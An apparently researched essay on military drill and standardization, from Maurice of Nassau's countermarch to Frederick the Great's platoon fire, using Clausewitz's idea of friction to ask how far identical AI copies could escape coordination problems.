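# Drill, doctrine and standardization: attempts to make soldiers interchangeable, and what they suggest about identical AI copies

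## What it means to make soldiers interchangeable, and what friction is

Soldiers are interchangeable when a commander can put any one of them in another's place and get the same result. No army has fully achieved this, but armies in Europe, and others that copied them, have worked toward it since the 1590s. At first they trained men to load, march and turn in the same way at the same word of command. Later they wrote down routines for recurring tasks and taught officers a common way of thinking about battle. In the twentieth century some armies treated trained soldiers as spare parts, to be sent wherever a unit had a gap. Interchangeability is useful because a commander who knows what any company will do on a given order can plan without knowing the men in it.

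The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) brought the term "friction" into military thought. It refers to the many small difficulties that accumulate in a real operation and make it fall short of the plan. Armies tried to make soldiers alike partly to reduce friction.

The record of that attempt has lately become relevant to artificial intelligence, because some writers expect copies of one AI model to work together without the frictions of human organizations. In his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies staffed by such copies, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", though he was only 25% sure that this picture was roughly right. Armies have tried for longer than any other organization to make people work together in this way. Their record is only a partial test, because soldiers were never identical. When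 drilled men failed to act together, the cause may have been differences that drill had not removed, which exact copies might not have. But copies would still face the causes that lay outside the men, such as the weather or the enemy.

### Friction

Clausewitz's earliest known use of the word "friction" is in a letter to his future wife, Marie von Brühl. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, dates the letter to 29 September 1806, when Clausewitz was in the field with a grenadier battalion, less than three weeks before the French beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that his gifted teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, was "paralyzed by constant friction with the opinions of others". In this earliest known use, the word referred to disagreement among senior officers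 rather than to anything the soldiers in the ranks did.

He then widened the idea of friction. In a lecture at the Berlin war college in 1811, he named two sources: chance events, which touch everything, and the difficulties that keep an army from carrying out a precise plan accurately. An essay he wrote for the Prussian crown prince the next year lists eight. An army knows too little about the enemy, and part of what it does know is rumour. It is unsure of its own strength and position. Its troops exaggerate their difficulties, reality differs from what everyone expected, and the army is never as strong as it looks on paper. Supplying it is hard, and commanders drop well-considered plans once they see the battlefield. Most of these problems concern what people know and whether they keep their nerve, and only a few have much to do with how well a soldier handles his musket.

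All this was aimed at a school of theorists who hoped to turn war into something like a natural science. Watts gives the example of Dietrich von Bülow, a former officer who had never held a command. In 1804 Bülow argued that success depended largely on the angle formed by two lines drawn from the ends of an army's base of operations to its objective. If the angle was 90 degrees or more, victory was as certain as anyone could reasonably expect.

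Clausewitz's *On War*, the unfinished book his widow published after his death, answers this way of thinking with the example of an ordinary journey. Towards evening, a traveller expects to cover the last two stages of his day's journey easily, four or five leagues on a highway with post-horses, which travellers hired and changed at stations along the route. But at the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, the night is dark, and after a great deal of trouble he is glad to reach the next station and its miserable lodging. Nobody opposed him, and nothing dramatic happened. Clausewitz thought all of war was like this, except that its petty circumstances are infinite in number and no one can properly describe them on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. He called the whole difference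 between real war and war on paper "friction".

Clausewitz then argues that every part of an army consists of individuals, each of whom, in the standard modern translation that the Dupuy Institute quotes, "retains his potential of friction". In theory, a battalion's commander is responsible for carrying out his orders and discipline binds the men into one piece, so the battalion should run with very little friction, like a beam turning on an iron pin. In practice, even the least important man can, by chance, delay it or throw it into disorder. Danger and physical exertion make friction so much worse that Clausewitz was willing to count them as its greatest causes.

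Making soldiers alike can remove the friction that comes from differences among them, but not the friction that comes from their number. The battalion in that passage is already disciplined, and it still has friction. Clausewitz's complaint is that it contains many men, any one of whom can be late, lost or frightened at the wrong moment, and not that the men differ from one another. Five hundred men with the same training and temperament would still be separate people standing in different places.

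The other source of friction Clausewitz names is chance, and here the comparison with a machine fails. Friction in a machine is limited to the few points where parts touch, but in an army it is everywhere, so accidents can happen anywhere. His examples are about weather. Fog hides the enemy until too late, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a report from reaching the general. Rain leaves cavalry stuck in heavy ground when it should be charging. It also makes a battalion late by turning a three-hour march into one of eight hours, which would happen even if the men were perfectly uniform.

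Uniformity, then, could at best remove part of friction. Watts helps to say which part. He separates friction "in the narrow sense", the resistance that arises inside one's own force from the dealings of its many men and machines, from chance, and then collects the remaining sources scattered through *On War*. His full list has eight entries:

- danger
- physical exertion
- uncertain or faulty information
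- friction in the narrow sense
- chance events
- physical and political limits on the use of force
- the unpredictability of an enemy with a will of his own
- a mismatch between the ends of a war and the means

Making one's own soldiers alike directly addresses only one of these eight kinds of friction, the narrow kind. It may also help with danger and exertion, if men who have practised a movement often enough can still perform it when terrified or worn out, and with information, if every report comes in the same form. It is hard to see how it could reduce the other four. The list is Watts's reconstruction of where Clausewitz was heading, and Watts grants that it goes well beyond the usual readings, so little should depend on the exact number. However, Clausewitz's chapter on friction already discusses individuals and chance together, which is enough to support the point.

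Clausewitz writes that a strong will can overcome friction, but that it wears down the army along with the obstacles. In the last chapter of Book I, he names only one oil that can reduce this friction, an army's habituation to war. Habit steadies the body under exertion, the mind in danger and the judgement against first impressions. He compares the experienced soldier to an eye in a dark room, which widens its pupil to take in what little light there is and gradually makes out the objects, while the novice sees only darkness.

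No general can give his army this experience on demand, and peacetime manoeuvres are a weak substitute. Clausewitz still thought them much more valuable than training that consists of "mere mechanical exercises of routine", provided they include some of the causes of friction. Leaders at every level then have to use their judgement, and soldiers do not meet everything for the first time in war. Even one earlier encounter makes a difficulty partly familiar. A young soldier on an exhausting march, for example, tends to conclude that somebody in charge has blundered, and he loses heart. If he has been on such marches in peacetime, which train the mind more than the body, he knows better. Clausewitz also advised states long at peace to hire a few foreign officers who had seen recent fighting, or to send some of their own to wherever a war was going on.

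Habituation prepares soldiers for unavoidable difficulties by exposing them to disorder, which is nearly the opposite of what a parade ground provides, so Clausewitz is not advising armies to make soldiers alike. He does not call drill useless, but he ranks an army that has only drilled below one that has practised under friction. This is a veteran's opinion, and he does not compare armies to support it.

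### Four kinds of sameness

Armies have meant at least four different things by making soldiers alike, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The oldest of the modern attempts standardized movement through drill, the repeated practice of fixed movements on command until they become automatic. At the order to load, every musketeer in the company goes through the same motions in the same sequence. Colonels left to themselves would soon teach different sequences, so armies issued regulations, the official books that fix drill and formations for a whole army. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) begins the history of the Army's written guidance with one such book, the regulations that Baron von Steuben wrote for the troops of the young United States.

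A standard operating procedure is a written routine that sets out what anyone in a given post should do in a recurring situation. For example, whoever is on duty sends a report in the same format, with the same items in the same order. Under the official definition in the U.S. Army's *Army Tactical Standard Operating Procedures* (2011), a procedure should cover only those features of operations that a unit can standardize "without loss of effectiveness", and it applies unless someone orders otherwise. The Army expects such procedures to shorten training, speed up work, and reduce errors, skipped steps and the loss of knowledge that nobody wrote down.

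The same manual also cautions units against "unthinking dependence on outdated written procedures" and tells them to change some procedures as fast as their missions change. Yet the Army's standardization policy, which the manual cites with approval, aims to eliminate local modifications to approved practice. Each aim is sensible on its own, but units that keep revising their procedures to suit their own missions will end up with different procedures, even if nobody makes a mistake.

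Doctrine is meant to make an army's leaders alike in how they judge what to do, by teaching them shared principles. The U.S. Army calls its doctrine authoritative but says that it "requires judgment in application" and is not a catalogue of answers to specific problems. Its example is a commander who changes the main effort, the part of the force whose task matters most at that moment. Subordinates who share the doctrine know that priority in fire support and supply generally moves with it, so they can act without waiting for detailed orders. The Army says that units with such a common approach can synchronize themselves, but this is what it hopes its doctrine will do, and its primer gives no measurement of how often it happens. The Army also concedes that more doctrine is not always better. Fewer than 40 field service regulations and drill manuals in the early 1900s grew to more than 500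 field manuals, and leaders sometimes struggled to tell what everyone had to know from what concerned only one branch.

The last kind of sameness is between people, as when a trained rifleman whom nobody in the squad has met replaces a wounded one. In individual replacement, an army fills losses by sending single soldiers to units in the field instead of rotating whole units. One reason the U.S. Army gives for making procedures more similar across its units is that reassigned soldiers would learn a new unit's ways sooner. Its policy also lists reducing the harm from "personnel turbulence" among the purposes of standardization. An army would not need such a policy if its qualified soldiers could already join any unit without difficulty.

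Each way of making soldiers interchangeable addresses a different kind of friction. Drill addresses soldiers who move late, and standard procedures address reports that leave out information the general needs. Common doctrine might have prevented some of Scharnhorst's quarrels. Replacement addresses the sixth item in Clausewitz's essay for the crown prince, that an army is weaker in the field than on paper.

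An army can have any one of them without the others. Soldiers may load in perfect time under generals who cannot agree where to send them. Two officers with the same doctrine will often give different orders because they face different situations, and a captain who judges that his men should scatter among the trees has to break the line that the drill book prescribes. A newcomer may know every movement and every report format but not which of his new comrades he can rely on, or what the sergeant's silence means. Men who have served together for years may manage very well with hardly any written procedure, but they struggle once half of them are gone, along with what those men knew.

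## The first modern drill: the Dutch army from the 1590s

Modern drill began as a way of coping with a slow gun. In the 1590s the Dutch Republic was fighting for its independence from Spain, and many of its infantrymen carried matchlocks, guns that went off when a smouldering cord, the match, touched the powder. The soldier poured loose powder and a lead ball down the muzzle while the match was still alight, and had to do so without setting fire to himself or shooting a neighbour. An expert could get off one shot every two minutes, according to the University of Oregon's *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century Europe?*

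Infantry who all fired at once were nearly defenceless until they had reloaded. The history blog Book and Sword's *Aelian and Fire by Countermarch* (2018) explains that an enemy with pikes or lances could reach them first, and that a cheap sword or a musket swung as a club was little use against those weapons. When more than two or three ranks fired together, the men also tended to shoot, deafen or set fire to one another.

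### The countermarch

Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Republic's army, and his cousin William Louis of Nassau, who led the troops of Friesland, looked for an answer in ancient books. Both had studied at Leiden, where the classical scholar Justus Lipsius taught. Lipsius held that skill and drill usually won battles, rather than numbers and blind courage. On 8 December 1594 William Louis wrote Maurice a long letter about ancient tactics. *From the House of Orange to the House of Bush*, by the historian Geoffrey Parker, treats this letter as the origin of European volley fire. William Louis began with the ranks of the Roman army, as described in a handbook attributed to the Byzantine emperor Leo VI. He then translated 34 terms from Aelian, who had written on Greek drill for the emperor Trajan, and discussed how ancient infantry manoeuvred to throw their javelins rank by rank. On the last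 page he applied this rank-by-rank method to guns.

In his version, the men of the first rank fire together, then march to the rear and reload. The second rank fires next and does the same, followed by the other ranks, and the first is ready again before the last has fired. The formation holds its ground if each new rank steps forward into the empty place before firing, and moves back by the depth of one rank with each volley if the ranks fire from where they stand.

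The men going to the rear walked between the files (the columns of soldiers standing one behind another), so the files had to be spaced correctly. According to an early English drill book in the Linguistic DNA collection, pikemen awaiting a charge could close to a foot and a half between files, but musketeers always had to keep at least three feet between files so they had room to use their weapons.

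William Louis drew lines of small dots to show Maurice the path of each rank. He expected laughter and asked that it stay indoors and among friends. He also wanted to keep the method from Sir Francis Vere, who commanded the English troops in Dutch service, because Vere might copy it.

William Louis was not the first to think of volley fire. In Japan, the warlord Oda Nobunaga had 3,000 men fire in sequence at Nagashino in 1575. Martín de Eguiluz, a Spanish veteran, wrote in 1586 of small files of musketeers keeping up a constant fire, which Parker thinks sounds remarkably like a countermarch. Book and Sword cites the historian Tonio Andrade, who uses the Ming general Qi Jiguang's writings as evidence of an arquebus volley technique in China around 1560. An Ottoman chronicler described janissaries firing by ranks in 1595. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, accepts that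 armies elsewhere used volleys at about the same time, but still credits William Louis with the European version, because he could make soldiers do it, while other European writers could only describe it.

Training the soldiers took years. William Louis started drilling his regiment in 1590, and his secretary recalled that the first attempts went very badly and struck many people as strange and laughable. Maurice tried his exercises on a hundred men in The Hague, then on a battalion. In August 1595 he assembled a third of the army, between 2,000 and 2,500 men, and had them turn, wheel, divide and re-form until they were used to keeping their ranks and files. After that the troops drilled daily. They had to learn to stand fast while the men in front of them walked away from the enemy, which would ordinarily have meant the line was breaking.

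### De Gheyn's postures

The countermarch fixed where each man went, but the ranks could fire in a steady rhythm only if the men also loaded at about the same speed. Between 1596 and 1598, William Louis's brother Johan made drawings that split the handling of each weapon into steps, and sent them to Maurice. In 1607 Maurice authorized the engraver Jacob de Gheyn to publish a manual based on them, *The Exercise of Armes*, with 117 large plates and the words of command. Its three parts cover the musket, the pike and the caliver, a lighter firearm.

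*3. Caliver Man. Drawing for the exercise of armes 1607*, at Royal Museums Greenwich, shows a soldier holding up his gun with his right hand at the command "Unshoulder your Peece". Taking it in the left hand is a separate posture, number 4. At number 14, in the same collection, he removes the burning match from the lock and holds it between his fingers. He does not put away his ramming stick until number 29. Because the drill separated these movements, an officer could call out each one, see who had fallen behind, and teach a recruit the one he kept getting wrong.

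Parker compares these plates with a Japanese gunnery manual of the same period, in which 30 of the 32 pictures show positions for aiming, such as kneeling or shooting from a boat. De Gheyn gave 41 plates to handling the gun and one to firing it. Unlike the Japanese instructors, who were training marksmen, de Gheyn's readers were training men to be ready to fire at the same moment.

Maurice and William Louis also wanted the guns to be alike. In 1599 they sent five model muskets to Dutch arms makers, with orders that all future weapons follow the design and fire a ball of standard size. Mismatched sizes caused trouble for English troops in Ireland in the 1640s, who opened their barrels of bullets, found most a size too large for their muskets, and had to gnaw off the extra lead. The Dutch standardized equipment only as far as necessary. The Virginia Department of Historic Resources notes that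 the men in one of de Gheyn's groups would not all have had exactly the same equipment.

### The arithmetic of a volley

Suppose a formation has *n* ranks, and a man needs *T* seconds to fire, walk to the rear, reload and be ready again. If the ranks take turns at even intervals, the formation can fire a volley every *T/n* seconds. With ten ranks and a *T* of 60, it can fire every six seconds. At the Oregon figure of two minutes a shot, the same ten ranks can fire every twelve seconds.

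The countermarch spreads shots out so that the enemy never faces a line of empty guns, but it doesn't increase the number of shots. Two hundred men who each need a minute per shot fire 200 balls a minute whether they stand in ten ranks or shoot whenever they like. Parrott (1985), in *Strategy and Tactics in the Thirty Years' War*, points out that if a formation is too deep, the first rank reloads before the others have finished firing, and its men stand waiting with loaded guns. The Dutch began with ten ranks and later went down to eight and then six.

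All this assumes that the men are ready on time. A rank that fires together has to wait for its slowest man, so a fast loader doesn't help it fire sooner. If each man is late with probability *p*, and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one of *m* men is late is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

| Chance that any one man is late | One rank of 20 | Ten ranks, 200 men | 600 men |
|---|---|---|---|
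| 2% | 33% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 45% |

At ten volleys a minute, men who are late 2% of the time would hold up their ranks about three times a minute. Training that cut lateness to 0.5% would reduce this to about once a minute. But a movement that needs all 600 men to act at the same instant would still go wrong nearly half the time, even if each man were 99.9% reliable. For it to go wrong only one time in ten, each man could be late only about once in 5,700 attempts. Clausewitz traced this friction to the number of men in a battalion.

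The table is only an illustration. In battle, delays often have a common cause, such as rain that wets the match of several neighbouring men at once. Such delays come in bunches, so they affect fewer volleys than the table implies, but an affected volley may lose half a rank. An officer can also give the order before every man is ready. If one man in twenty is unready, he loses a twentieth of the volley but keeps his rhythm. The countermarch could therefore work despite a good deal of human variation, as long as nobody insisted on a perfect volley.

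### Nieuwpoort, 1600

The new drill had its first large test in the open field on 2 July 1600, on the beach and dunes near Nieuwpoort in Flanders. The Republic's politicians had overridden sceptical commanders and sent the army to capture Dunkirk. *A Spanish-Dutch Military Confrontation* (Kist, 1995) describes a plan that depended on secrecy and a very strict timetable. More than 1,200 mostly small ships landed 13,000 infantry and 2,700 cavalry, but transport went worse than planned, and by 1 July the army was a week behind. The Spanish, whose intelligence was better than the Dutch had expected, caught up with Maurice as he was crossing a river and destroyed a large part of his rearguard. The army had drilled daily for five years, but this did not prevent the delay, the misjudgment of Spanish intelligence or the loss of the rearguard.

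The Dutch won the next day's battle, but it is hard to say how much the countermarch contributed, because none of the witnesses Parker quotes describes ranks firing and filing to the rear. Mario Stivive, who fought on the Spanish side, saw 4,000 musketeers in one block at the front of Maurice's army and great smoke from their guns. The commander of the Dutch cavalry wrote of a hail of shot. Parker infers that the musketeers must have used the countermarch, since so many men in one block could not otherwise have kept up a steady fire, but he concedes that it could have been an ordinary long firefight. Vere thought the ground had "utterly taken from us" the agility in which the Dutch expected to excel, but he was severely wounded early in the battle and did not see the rest.

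Kist gives three reasons for the victory. Maurice's smaller units manoeuvred better, his guns were better placed and fired canister, and he kept a cavalry reserve hidden behind the dunes until the last moment. Only the first owes much to drill. The battle was also a poor comparison of drilled and undrilled troops, because the Spanish drilled too. In 1588, two years before William Louis began, a Spanish colonel newly arrived in Flanders was exercising his men two or three times a week.

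Despite the victory, Maurice gave up on the Flemish coast and withdrew. Parker (2007), in *The Limits to Revolutions in Military Affairs*, uses volley fire and this battle to examine what such innovations can and cannot do. He later summed up the limit as strategic. Dutch volleys had repelled the enemy, but the army still had to retreat, and its leaders became so cautious that they fought no more land battles for many decades. William Louis urged Maurice to fight battles only when absolutely necessary. In 1614, twenty years after his letter about the countermarch, he reminded Maurice that the outcome of war depends on fortune, like a game of dice.

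### How the drill spread

Other armies copied the Dutch. De Gheyn's manual came out simultaneously in Dutch and English, and soon after in Danish, French and German. By 1609 a Frankfurt printer was selling a cheap pirated version. Brandenburg asked for two Dutch drillmasters in 1610, and Dutch sergeants went on to train militias in Saxony, the Palatinate and several other German states. In 1616 Johan of Nassau opened a military academy at Siegen, where a six-month course taught only the Dutch system. Myles Standish drilled his men in the Dutch fashion as soon as they left the *Mayflower*.

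The most important pupil was Gustavus Adolphus, king of Sweden from 1611 to 1632. He used squadrons of about 500 men, close to the Dutch battalion of 550. But he joined several squadrons into brigades, which had the weight to attack (Parrott 2001, *Richelieu's Army*). The Swedes also fired salvos, with several ranks shooting at once. Gustavus taught the methods in person, and a Scottish colonel in his service recalled him showing soldiers how to fire and reload lying down.

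Troops who had half learned the drill could be worse off than if they had never learned it. In Ireland in 1641, an officer ordered some raw English soldiers to countermarch at the wrong moment. The men stood "in doubt which way they were to turn their faces", the enemy attacked, and the musketeers threw down their weapons and ran.

### Whether drill won battles

Historians still disagree about what the drill achieved. In *The Dutch Army and the Military Revolutions, 1588-1688* (2010), van Nimwegen credits Maurice and William Louis with turning unreliable mercenaries into a disciplined force, and with a tactical revolution that profoundly affected battle. In an earlier article, *Het Staatse leger en de militaire revolutie van de vroegmoderne tijd*, he had denied that the new tactics also reformed the army as an organization.

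Parrott doubts even drill's effect on battle. He argues that in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) good infantry behind prepared positions could stop almost any frontal attack, whatever drill the attackers used. At Nördlingen in 1634, troops on the Swedish side assaulted the Spanish positions fifteen times and failed. Battles between experienced armies were usually decided on the wings, where the winning cavalry could turn and attack the enemy's flank or rear. A volley into a steady formation left a barrier of dead and wounded that the attackers had to climb over, rather than a gap they could charge through.

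He adds that the German Protestant armies that adopted the small Dutch units suffered one major defeat after another until 1631. Those armies were newly raised, and Parrott thinks they probably chose small units to make up for a shortage of veterans. Their defeats show that drill could not replace experience, but they are weak evidence that drill was useless, because undrilled recruits might have done even worse.

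Parker responds by citing the battle of Lützen in 1632, where both sides drew up their musketeers in ranks. Archaeologists there have examined 47 skeletons from a mass grave and found that more of the men had died from bullets than from blades. Most of the nearly 3,000 bullets they recovered were the same calibre. This is good evidence that muskets did much of the killing, at least in that part of the field, but not that the timing of the volleys mattered, since a musket ball is just as deadly when soldiers fire at will. Parrott suspects that coordinated salvos were mostly a by-product of teaching recruits to load by numbers, which they needed to fire at a reasonable rate.

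Parrott also warns against taking the manuals as a record of what soldiers did. In the regiments he studied, manoeuvres depended less on the officers than on veterans, whom each company placed at the front, middle and rear of every file to make sure recruits obeyed orders and kept their places. He suggests that only a state without such men needed instructions as elaborate as the Dutch ones. If he is right, the drill book was partly a substitute for veterans, and the armies that had them relied on a few men in each file whom no recruit could replace.

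## Prussian drill and what happened to it in battle, 1713 to 1763

By 1713, when Frederick William I became king of Prussia, European infantry no longer needed the countermarch. Soldiers carried flintlocks, which made their own spark instead of needing a burning match, and a bayonet on the muzzle had replaced the pike. A man could now reload where he stood. The king and his chief drillmaster, Prince Leopold of Anhalt-Dessau, spent the next 27 years training Prussian soldiers to load, march and turn faster and more uniformly than anyone else's, though they saw little fighting. Frederick II, later called the Great, inherited the army in 1740 and took it to war the same year. By 1763 he had fought three wars against Austria, the last of them against France and Russia as well.

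Foreign officers studied this army closely. *Das preußische Militär aus der Sicht der französischen Offiziere*, a study of French officers' views, quotes one account that attributes the king's power more to the superior order in his regiments than to the intrinsic worth of his troops. Such an army would be strong whoever served in it.

### Loading, marching and firing

A Prussian musketeer loaded from a paper cartridge that held the powder and the ball. He bit off the end, shook a little powder into the pan beside the lock, shut it, and poured the rest down the barrel with the ball and the paper on top. Then he pulled the ramrod from under the barrel, turned it round, pushed the charge down, put the rod back and brought the musket up to fire. The drill book of 1750 broke this into many tiny steps, as the historian Alexander Burns notes in *Parade Expectations and Campaign Realities* (2017),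 on his blog Kabinettskriege. The army also chose men whose bodies suited the work. A tall man could load a long musket faster, and Hohrath, in the Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *The military in the Seven Years' War* (2022), gives the minimum height for peacetime conscripts as 1.72 metres, far above the average of the time.

Most armies used wooden ramrods. A frightened man who rammed too hard could snap his and be unable to load. Leopold gave his own regiment iron ramrods around 1700, and the rest of the Prussian infantry had them within about twenty years. An iron rod helps any soldier, clumsy or skilled, so this part of Prussia's advantage did not depend on the men being alike. Hohrath credits the infantry with more than three shots a minute. Defense and Freedom's *Prussian infantry singlemindedness* (2022), a post on a military blog, puts the Prussians of 1741 at about three and the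 Austrians facing them at about two. At three shots a minute, a man with sixty cartridges would run out in twenty minutes.

Leopold also taught the infantry the cadenced step, in which every man puts the same foot down at the same moment. When several hundred men each walk at their own pace, their line soon becomes uneven. If two neighbours' strides differ by two centimetres, one is four metres ahead of the other after two hundred steps unless one of them corrects. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, armies that did not march in step had to halt repeatedly while officers and sergeants pushed men back into place. Prussian soldiers could advance with their elbows touching and needed fewer halts.

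When the battalion reached the enemy, its platoons fired in a fixed sequence so that some muskets were always loaded. Before the battle, officers had divided the men, who stood three deep, into eight platoons numbered along the line. In one simple sequence, platoons 1, 3, 5 and 7 fire in turn, followed by 2, 4, 6 and 8, and by then the first platoon has reloaded. The calculation is the same as for the countermarch, with platoons in place of ranks. If each man needs 20 seconds to reload, eight platoons can deliver a volley every 2.5 seconds, and if he needs 30 seconds, every 3.75 seconds.

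Faster loading also raised the total number of shots, which the countermarch had never done. Six hundred men firing three shots a minute fire 1,800 balls in that time, against 1,200 at two shots a minute. Small platoons also had to wait for latecomers less often. If each man is late one time in 200, a platoon of 75 has to wait 31% of the time, against 95% for a battalion of 600. The firing sequence was the weakness, because each platoon's officer had to see or hear the platoon before his own to know when to fire.

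The third platoon had the same muskets and training as the fourth, but fired at a different moment because someone had assigned it a different number. Computer scientists would call this symmetry breaking. Without the numbers, a battalion of perfectly uniform soldiers would have fired all at once and been left with empty muskets. The numbers had little to do with whom a man knew. A battalion normally had five companies of musketeers but fought as eight platoons, so the platoons cut across companies, and a soldier might fire on the order of an officer who was not his own captain.

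Officers and sergeants known as file closers walked behind the line. Their main task was to keep the line straight when it turned and to close the gaps left by losses (Querengässer 2025, in *Storia Militare Moderna (6)*), though they are notorious for driving back men who tried to run. A man who stepped into a dead man's place took over a part in the drill that he already knew.

Armies marched in columns, because roads are narrow, and fought in lines, because only the men near the front can shoot. The Prussians changed quickly from one to the other. In the simplest method, each platoon in the column followed the one ahead at a distance equal to its own width. On command, every platoon swung through a quarter circle, like a door on its hinges, and the column became a line facing to the side. Each platoon's place in the column therefore determined its place in the line. The method worked only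 if the distances were right. In an army of twenty battalions, with 160 platoons, an extra half pace between each platoon and the next would leave 80 paces of gaps in the line. If the platoons bunched up, there would not be room for everyone. Marching in step helped keep the distances right.

### Mollwitz and Leuthen

Frederick fought his first battle at Mollwitz, in Silesia, on 10 April 1741. Austrian horsemen routed the Prussian cavalry, and Frederick's officers persuaded him to leave the field. Person writes on the Warfare History Network website that when someone asked Field Marshal Kurt von Schwerin to cover the army's retreat, he replied that he would retreat "over the bodies of the enemy". His infantry then advanced, firing volleys that sounded like continuous thunder, and the Austrian infantry would not attack it. Defense and Freedom attributes the result to the strain of standing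 under fire one and a half times as fast as one's own.

Rate of fire probably did matter, but the Prussians also had considerably more infantry on the field than the Austrians, so they would have fired more shots even at equal speed. They won even though casualties were about equal, at somewhere between 4,500 and 5,000 on each side. The better evidence for drill is that the Prussian infantry stayed in formation after its cavalry had fled and its king had left. A Hungarian officer on the losing side, quoted in a Kabinettskriege post on skirmishers, complained that his army had not sent a platoon ahead of each battalion to attack first, which he thought was the only way to strike at such a well-trained enemy.

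Leuthen, on 5 December 1757, showed what the marching drill could do. Frederick had about 35,000 men. The Austrians had about 65,000, in a line several miles long. Frederick's advance guard appeared opposite the northern end of the line, and the Austrians sent their reserves there. The main Prussian army then turned south in columns, passed along the Austrian front behind a row of low hills, and wheeled into line opposite the southern end. In an attack known as the oblique order, the battalions advanced one after another from the right, each starting about fifty paces behind its neighbour. The Austrians had to turn their whole army to face a new direction, and their troops crowded together around the village of Leuthen as they did so. They held out there until the Prussian cavalry defeated the Austrian cavalry late in the day. Prussian generals were still trying to reproduce the attack half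 a century later.

Frederick's march around the Austrian flank at Leuthen depended on drill, because the Austrians would have seen an army that needed half an afternoon to form a line and moved to meet it. But he also needed the hills to hide his march, which he knew from peacetime manoeuvres, and he needed the Austrians to believe his feint at the other end of their line. Six months earlier, at Kolin in Bohemia, he had tried a similar march in full view of an Austrian army on higher ground. The Austrians shifted to meet him, some of his battalions turned off to attack too early, and he lost more than a third of his men. His infantry used the same drill at both battles and was, if anything, better trained at Kolin, because more of its peacetime soldiers were still alive.

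### Platoon fire under fire

The 1750 drill book never allowed a man to fire on his own, but soldiers' accounts cited by Burns mention men firing individually in the confusion of battle. The best known is by Ulrich Bräker, a poor Swiss whom recruiters had tricked into the Prussian army. He fought at Lobositz, in northern Bohemia, on 1 October 1756, in the first battle of the Seven Years' War. His regiment was clearing Pandurs, Austrian light troops from the Balkans, off a hillside. In the translation Burns gives in Kabinettskriege's *How Accurate were Regular Soldiers in the Mid-Eighteenth Century?* (2017), Bräker says he was beside himself with heat and excitement. He fired nearly all his sixty cartridges without stopping, until his musket was almost red-hot and he had to carry it by the sling. He did not believe he had hit anyone and wrote that "it all went into thin air".

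Bräker was loading quickly and without fear, as the drill was supposed to make him do, but he had stopped waiting for anybody's order. One reason such orders failed was noise. Another Prussian at Lobositz wrote to his wife that the battle lasted from six in the morning until four in the afternoon and that the shooting was so loud that "no-one could hear a word of what anyone was saying". An officer who cannot hear the platoon before his own does not know when his turn has come, and his men cannot hear him give the order. Smoke also hid the line. A fast loader under fire has a strong reason not to wait for the slower man beside him, and once a few men have fired out of turn, the rest have less reason to wait because the platoon can no longer fire together.

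Lobositz alone is not a fair test of the system, because the men were climbing over walls and among trees, where no battalion could have kept its platoons in order. Bräker also published his account in 1789, more than thirty years after the battle. Descriptions of battles on open ground are often too vague to show whether platoon firing held up. "Continuous thunder", for instance, could be a sequence of platoon volleys or a few thousand men firing as they pleased. But the collapse into individual fire appears in too many places to be peculiar to Lobositz. Burns devotes a chapter of *Infantry in Battle 1733–1783* to it, and calls that chapter in some ways the heart of the book. According to the outline quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 26-06* (2026), soldiers often ignored their officers' wishes about the range, intensity and duration of firefights. They also took cover, ran when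 the drill book required them to march, and avoided hand-to-hand fighting.

Soldiers in different armies behaved in much the same way, so a few badly trained men were probably not to blame. Noise, smoke and danger affected everyone in the line at once, and making the men more alike would not have reduced these conditions.

A battalion firing at will did not necessarily shoot less, since each man could fire as fast as he was able, but its commander lost control of the fire. He no longer had a reserve of loaded muskets in case cavalry appeared, and he could not easily stop the shooting to order an advance. The Prussians may have kept some of this control with *Heckenfeuer*, which the historian Christopher Duffy called a kind of controlled skirmishing. Two files at a time stepped out in front of the battalion, fired, and went back to reload. Kabinettskriege points out that this kept up a small,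 steady fire while everyone else stayed loaded.

### Musket trials and the battlefield

In 1755 Frederick's general Hans Karl von Winterfeldt had two platoons of grenadiers fire at a screen about 30 feet wide and 30 feet high. They hit it with 46% of their shots at 150 paces (a little over 110 metres) and with 10 to 13% at 300 paces. The military writer Mauvillon reckoned that the Prussians fired 650,000 rounds when they beat the Austrians at Chotusitz in Bohemia on 17 May 1742, and that the Austrians had scarcely 2,500 dead and as many wounded. That is one casualty for every 130 shots, or just under 0.8%, and Mauvillon added that swords had caused some of the casualties. Burns takes both figures from Duffy, the trial from *The Army of Frederick the Great* and Mauvillon's calculation from *The Military Experience in the Age of Reason*.

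The Chotusitz figure is an estimate, but a believable one, since it equals nearly 11,000 men each firing all sixty cartridges in their pouches. Winterfeldt's figure was measured in a trial of only two platoons, and other trials gave quite different results.

| Trial | Size of target | Distance | Shots on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winterfeldt, 1755 | about 30 × 30 feet | 150 paces | 46% |
| | | 200 paces | 16.6% |
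| | | 300 paces | 10–13% |
| Prussian muskets, later tests | 6 feet high, 100 feet wide | 100 paces | 69% |
| | | 200 paces | 48% |
| Prussian, Bavarian and French trials, combined | 7 feet high, about 100 feet wide | 75 metres | 60% |
| | | 150 metres | 40% |
| | | 300 metres | 20% |
| Old muskets in a fixed frame, Graz, 1988–89 | 167 × 30 centimetres | 100 metres | 33–54% |

The later Prussian tests come from the shooting magazine all4shooters. The combined figures come from a nineteenth-century summary by Moritz Thierbach. In *Material Culture and Military History*, Krenn, Kalaus and Hall suspect that his summary is too optimistic.

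Krenn and Kalaus ran the Graz tests, which are the most useful for separating the weapon's inaccuracy from the soldier's. They clamped old guns from the Styrian armoury into a frame, aimed them at a target the size of a standing man and fired them electrically. Four smoothbore flintlocks hit it between a third and just over half of the time. A round ball picks up an uncontrollable spin in a smooth barrel and curves off course, so even identical soldiers with perfect aim would have missed a single enemy about half the time at that distance.

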